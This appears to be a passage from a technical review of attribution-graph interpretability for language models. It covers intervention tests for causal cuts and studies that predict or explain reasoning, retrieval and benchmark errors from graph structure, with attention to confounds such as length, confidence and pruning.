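For a convincing test, researchers should choose the cut before they intervene, using an unpruned graph or the model's weights, and predict what will happen if no path avoids it. The clearest prediction comes from two prompts that differ in only one respect, such as whether the city is Dallas or Oakland. If a set of nodes is a cut between the city and the answer, running the Dallas prompt with those nodes set to their values from the Oakland prompt should make every output probability match the Oakland prompt's. A change in the most likely answer is not enough, because a weaker path around those nodes could still carry information about Dallas.

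In the example graph, suppose a different prompt lowers b from 3 to 1. Then c falls from 5 to 3, and t falls from 5 to 3.4. Setting only c to 3 in the original run also lowers t to 3.4, so the change in b affects t only through c. Suppose instead that the prompt lowers a from 4 to 0. Then c again falls to 3, but t falls to 2.4. Setting only c to 3 still gives a t of 3.4, and the remaining drop of 1 comes through the edge from a to t, which bypasses c.

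The intervention has to change only the named nodes. This is difficult when directions overlap, since removing one also removes part of the others. Nanda expects errors in the Jacobian lens to matter more for interventions than for reading a model's activity, because removing a direction may leave much of the concept in place. If the cut contains several nodes, researchers should also test its subsets, as Qin and colleagues did, to see whether a smaller set is enough. If the behaviour persists after the intervention, they have to check whether the information took another path or later parts of the model compensated for the change.

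Comparing a cut with a control of the same size shows whether the damage is specific to that cut. Gurnee and colleagues used the weights alone to identify the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that copy J-space directions most strongly and accurately. They compared switching off these heads with switching off random sets of the same size in the same layers. In one test, they added a J-space direction, such as the one for "lightning", while the model read a question about whether it noticed an injected thought. The intact model named the right concept in 54% of trials. Switching off the selected heads reduced this to 9%, while switching off random heads caused no drop. On ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

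The selected heads therefore come close to being a cut for this kind of report, though 1% is another chosen threshold. The real cut would be smaller if switching off the top 0.5% reduced reports just as much, and it would include heads outside the original set if switching off the top 2% eliminated the remaining reports. Researchers should repeat such tests with different numbers of heads, pruning thresholds, values of k and ranges of layers. If the suspected bottleneck changes with each setting, it is probably an artifact of the method.

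## What the shape of a graph predicts about the answer

Researchers can use graphs without interpreting the nodes. They measure each graph's shape, such as the number of nodes or the length of the paths, and train a classifier to predict from these measurements whether the model's answer is wrong. If the predictions are accurate on new inputs, the graphs have some value that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

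### Checking reasoning steps

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which solved problems by writing out one step at a time. For each step, they used per-layer transcoders and *circuit-tracer* to build an attribution graph at the step's last token, then pruned it to 80% of the influence. They calculated three groups of measures:

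| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Whole graph | number of active features, nodes left after pruning, probability of the likeliest next token, entropy (how evenly the probabilities are spread) |
| Nodes | mean and maximum activation, average influence, influence of error nodes, active features in each layer |
| Topology | density, centrality, number of disconnected pieces, shortest path from a prompt token to an output |

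Density is the number of edges divided by the number of ordered pairs of nodes. The example graph has 6 edges and 20 such pairs, so its density is 0.30. Betweenness centrality, in its simplest form, counts the shortest paths between other nodes that run through a given node. When several paths between two nodes are equally short, each counts as an equal fraction. In the example graph, node a scores 1.5, node c scores 1 and node b scores 0.5. Node a scores highest because it lies on the shortest path from s to t, but 80% of the influence on t passes through c, so high betweenness is a poor sign of a bottleneck.

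The problems were Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Llama 3.3 70B labeled each step as correct or incorrect. For the Boolean and arithmetic problems, the researchers also checked the steps with a program and kept only those where both labels agreed. They dropped everything after the first error in a solution, because a step that calculates correctly from a wrong number is hard to label.

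The table gives AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 50%.

| Problems | Wrong steps | Best of ten simpler methods | Graph classifier | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 58.8% | 75.9% | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.5% | 92.5% | 37% |
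| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.6% | 70.2% | 80% |

The graph measures clearly contain information about errors, but the classifier is much less useful for detecting errors in practice, because they are rare. Of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong, and to catch 114 of them the classifier would also flag about 3,660 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues present it as a scientific tool, since building a graph for every step takes far too much computation for routine use.

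The comparison may also overstate the graphs' advantage. The simpler methods included classifiers trained directly on the model's internal activity, but these scored only 53% to 56%, and better ones may exist. For two of the three datasets, the logistic regression version did best when trained on the token embeddings, before the model had computed anything. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) reports scores above 90% for detecting wrong steps from internal activity without a graph, although on other datasets.

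Removing the fingerprint's topological measures, which describe the graph's shape most directly, lowered the arithmetic score the least, from 92.5% to 90.9%. Without the whole-graph measures it fell to 89.6%, and without the node measures to 88.3%.

The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks:

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
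| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that each task has its own kind of computational failure. The classifier may instead have learned facts about each dataset, such as how long its difficult problems tend to be. A score below 50% means the pattern it learned on one task was slightly misleading on another.

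In another experiment, they built graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step in question. These graphs scored 68.7% on Boolean problems, 86.0% on arithmetic and 70.3% on GSM8K, where they did as well as graphs built after the step. Much of the signal therefore exists before the error does and may reflect how difficult the next step is, which makes it harder to read the graph as a record of the mistake. Even the later graphs don't directly trace the wrong number, because their output nodes represent the token that follows the step. A graph built after "7 × 14 = 98" explains what the model writes after 98.

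The researchers also corrected two errors by changing features. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147. In the other case, strengthening a multiplication feature led the model to treat a minus sign as multiplication by −1, which changed its answer from −42 to the correct −41.

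These corrections show that the features influence which operation the model performs. They don't show that an unusual graph shape causes errors, because the researchers changed a feature with a known meaning, not the graph's density or centrality. Two selected examples also can't show how often such corrections work.

### Answers based on retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation adds documents from a search to the model's prompt. Models still give wrong answers when the documents contain the right one. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in attribution graphs. They added up the effects between transcoder features by token, so that each node stands for a token instead of a feature. For each of three sets of questions that require combining several passages, they compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers from Llama 3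 8B Instruct.

| Measure | In graphs of right answers |
|---|---|
| Longest path | longer |
| Average number of edges per node | higher |
| Density | higher |
| Share of node triples with no edges among them | lower |
| Share of triples in which two nodes point to the third | higher |
| Highest PageRank (a centrality score that sums to 1 over all nodes) | lower |

Qwen3 8B showed similar differences. Guo and colleagues interpret them as deeper reasoning that draws on more of the evidence.

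The six measures are not independent, however. In a graph with n nodes, density is the average number of edges at each node divided by 2(n − 1). The highest PageRank also tends to fall as a graph grows, because more nodes share the same total. Longer answers could therefore produce longer paths and lower PageRank without any better use of evidence, but they would less easily produce higher density. A graph with 100 nodes and 1,000 edges has a density of 0.10, and doubling both numbers halves the density, so size alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

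The paper's interpretation of branching triples doesn't match its definition. It defines a branching triple as two nodes pointing to a third, which means that information merges, but it treats a high share of these triples as a sign that information spreads out to several later nodes.

Guo and colleagues trained a neural network to detect wrong answers from the graphs, using 500 graphs per dataset for training and validation and another 500 for testing. On average, it was 11.53% more accurate than the only alternative they tested, asking the model whether its own answer was correct. This figure may be a relative improvement, since the paper describes a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% as 9%. Only the detector had learned from labelled examples, so a classifier trained on answer length and token probabilities would have been a fairer comparison.

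In prompts that mixed relevant and irrelevant passages, the question's tokens were more weakly connected to each other in the early layers when the model answered wrongly. To correct these errors, the researchers multiplied attention among those tokens by 1.5, halved early attention to the retrieved passages, and strengthened the link between the question and the answer in later layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of 34 out of 667 questions. This supports their idea that the model neglects the question, though they appear to have found the pattern and tested the fix on the same questions. The result is weaker evidence about graph shape, because they didn't check whether the corrected answers had deeper or denser graphs.

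### Failures on standard benchmarks

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used graphs to explain individual failures instead of predicting them. For each failure, they found the first token that sent the answer wrong and an alternative that would have put it right. They then traced the difference between the two logits back through the model with layer-wise relevance propagation, which scores each part roughly as

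relevance = activation × modified gradient

The nodes are whole residual stream vectors, so the method needs no transcoder and can handle prompts of more than 12,000 tokens.

Most failures dropped out before the analysis began:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Failures | Share suitable for analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | long tasks for AI agents | 300 | 17.0% |
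| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | programming | 270 | 19.6% |

The main reason was that the researchers could find no single token that corrected the answer, so failures that build up over several steps are probably underrepresented.

A simple map of which prompt tokens favoured the wrong answer was enough to explain most of the remaining failures on every benchmark except MATH. In a closer analysis of 57 failures from three benchmarks, 23 were unclear from this map alone, and the graph clarified some of them. In one, the model had to begin a suggested name with double angle brackets but wrote "First" instead. The graph showed that evidence for the brackets grew sharply at layer 16, but later layers added more evidence for "First".

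The graphs left many of the mathematical failures unexplained. In one, the model wrote that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4, then gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. A graph of whole residual stream vectors is too coarse to show how the model calculated the power. Judging whether a graph explains a failure is also partly subjective. Two annotators at first agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and their agreement on programming failures rose to 88% after they discussed their definitions.

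Tan and colleagues also checked whether the 23 unclear failures fell into types by graph structure. Grouping them by how relevance grew from layer to layer gave three clusters, one with only three cases. Grouping them by where the relevance came from gave different clusters, which matched the first set no better than chance. The failures did share some features, such as information from other tokens contributing most in the middle layers. But Guo and colleagues found heavier use of the middle layers in right answers, so a peak there can't by itself identify an error.

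### Length, confidence and pruning

Text length is one of three things that can change a graph's measurements without any change in how the model reasons. Zhao and colleagues' transcoders keep up to 128 features at each of 32 layers, so every token can add up to 4,096 active features. The total number of active features, one of their most predictive measures, is therefore probably close to proportional to the number of tokens.

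Output length can strongly predict errors. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length alone had an AUROC of up to 96.5% on competition mathematics. Counts of words such as "maybe" and "wait" had an AUROC of 80.7% for one model on another test, but only 47.4% after correcting for length. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined graphs of the written steps, not of the model's internal activity. Node counts, edge counts, density and degree together predicted correctness less well than length did, though a neural network trained on the full graphs did better than simpler methods.

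*How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) found that token count matched or beat an internal signal for two models on one set of short questions. Elsewhere, the signal generally kept its advantage over probability-based methods even without length as an input. This suggests that internal signals can add information beyond length, but does not establish it, since a signal that grows with length also carries information about length.

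The model's confidence directly affects the graph's size, because *circuit-tracer* includes more output nodes when the probability is spread over more tokens. The graph may have one output node for a confident prediction and ten for an uncertain one, with extra edges leading to each added node.

Pruning can change almost every measure, as the example graph shows:

| Measure | Full graph | Node b pruned | Edge a→t pruned |
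|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Steps in shortest path from s to t | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Highest betweenness | a, 1.5 | a, 2 | c, 3 |

Using one threshold for every graph makes the comparison consistent, but it can still shrink some graphs more than others, as it did with FLUX.1. The three studies dealt with these problems only in part:

| Study | Length | Confidence | Pruning threshold |
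|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | compared arithmetic problems with the same number of operators | tested the classifier without token probability and entropy | same for all graphs |
| Guo and colleagues | retrieved a fixed amount of text, but did not match answer length | compared the detector with the model's self-assessment | no comparison of thresholds |
| Tan and colleagues | no matching | required a logit difference above 1 and rescaled relevance | same rule for all graphs |

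Zhao and colleagues have the best controls. Their classifier outperformed the other methods at each level of arithmetic difficulty, so the length of the original expression can't explain all of its success. But later steps still come after more text, and the number of output nodes depends on the model's confidence. A stronger test would match right and wrong steps on length, position and confidence, then repeat the comparison at several pruning thresholds.

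*Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a different control, comparing graphs of correlated neurons with classifiers given only the average word vectors of the question and answer. The graphs were better at detecting made-up content. The paper treats this as evidence that the graphs contain relevant information, not as proof that they make a competitive detector.

### Predicting errors from an inaccurate graph

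A graph measure can predict errors even if the graph misrepresents the computation. Suppose a model makes more mistakes on long prompts, and longer prompts also produce graphs with more nodes. If we rewired all the graphs at random, their node counts wouldn't change, so they would still predict mistakes.

The parts of the computation that a graph fails to explain can also help predict errors. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to lines of Python, Java and C++ written by Gemma 2 2B. One of its measures is the total weight of edges from error nodes divided by the total weight of edges from features. The paper interprets a high ratio as a sign that the model is relying on opaque heuristics, but the ratio measures what the transcoder missed, not what kind of algorithm the model used. Transcoders may do worst on unusual text, where models probably also make more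 mistakes, so the ratio could predict errors even if it only reflects how badly the graph describes the model.

An accurate graph may also fail to reveal an error, because a model can follow its usual route with one slightly wrong value. When Zhao and colleagues plotted their measures in two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense group inside the area covered by correct ones.

Researchers could test whether the paths matter by shuffling each graph's edges, keeping its nodes and activations, and retraining the classifier. If the score hardly changed, the predictions would depend little on which nodes the edges connect. Shuffling might have only a small effect, since removing the topological measures lowered the score by only 1.6 percentage points, but the influence scores kept in that test also depend on the edges.
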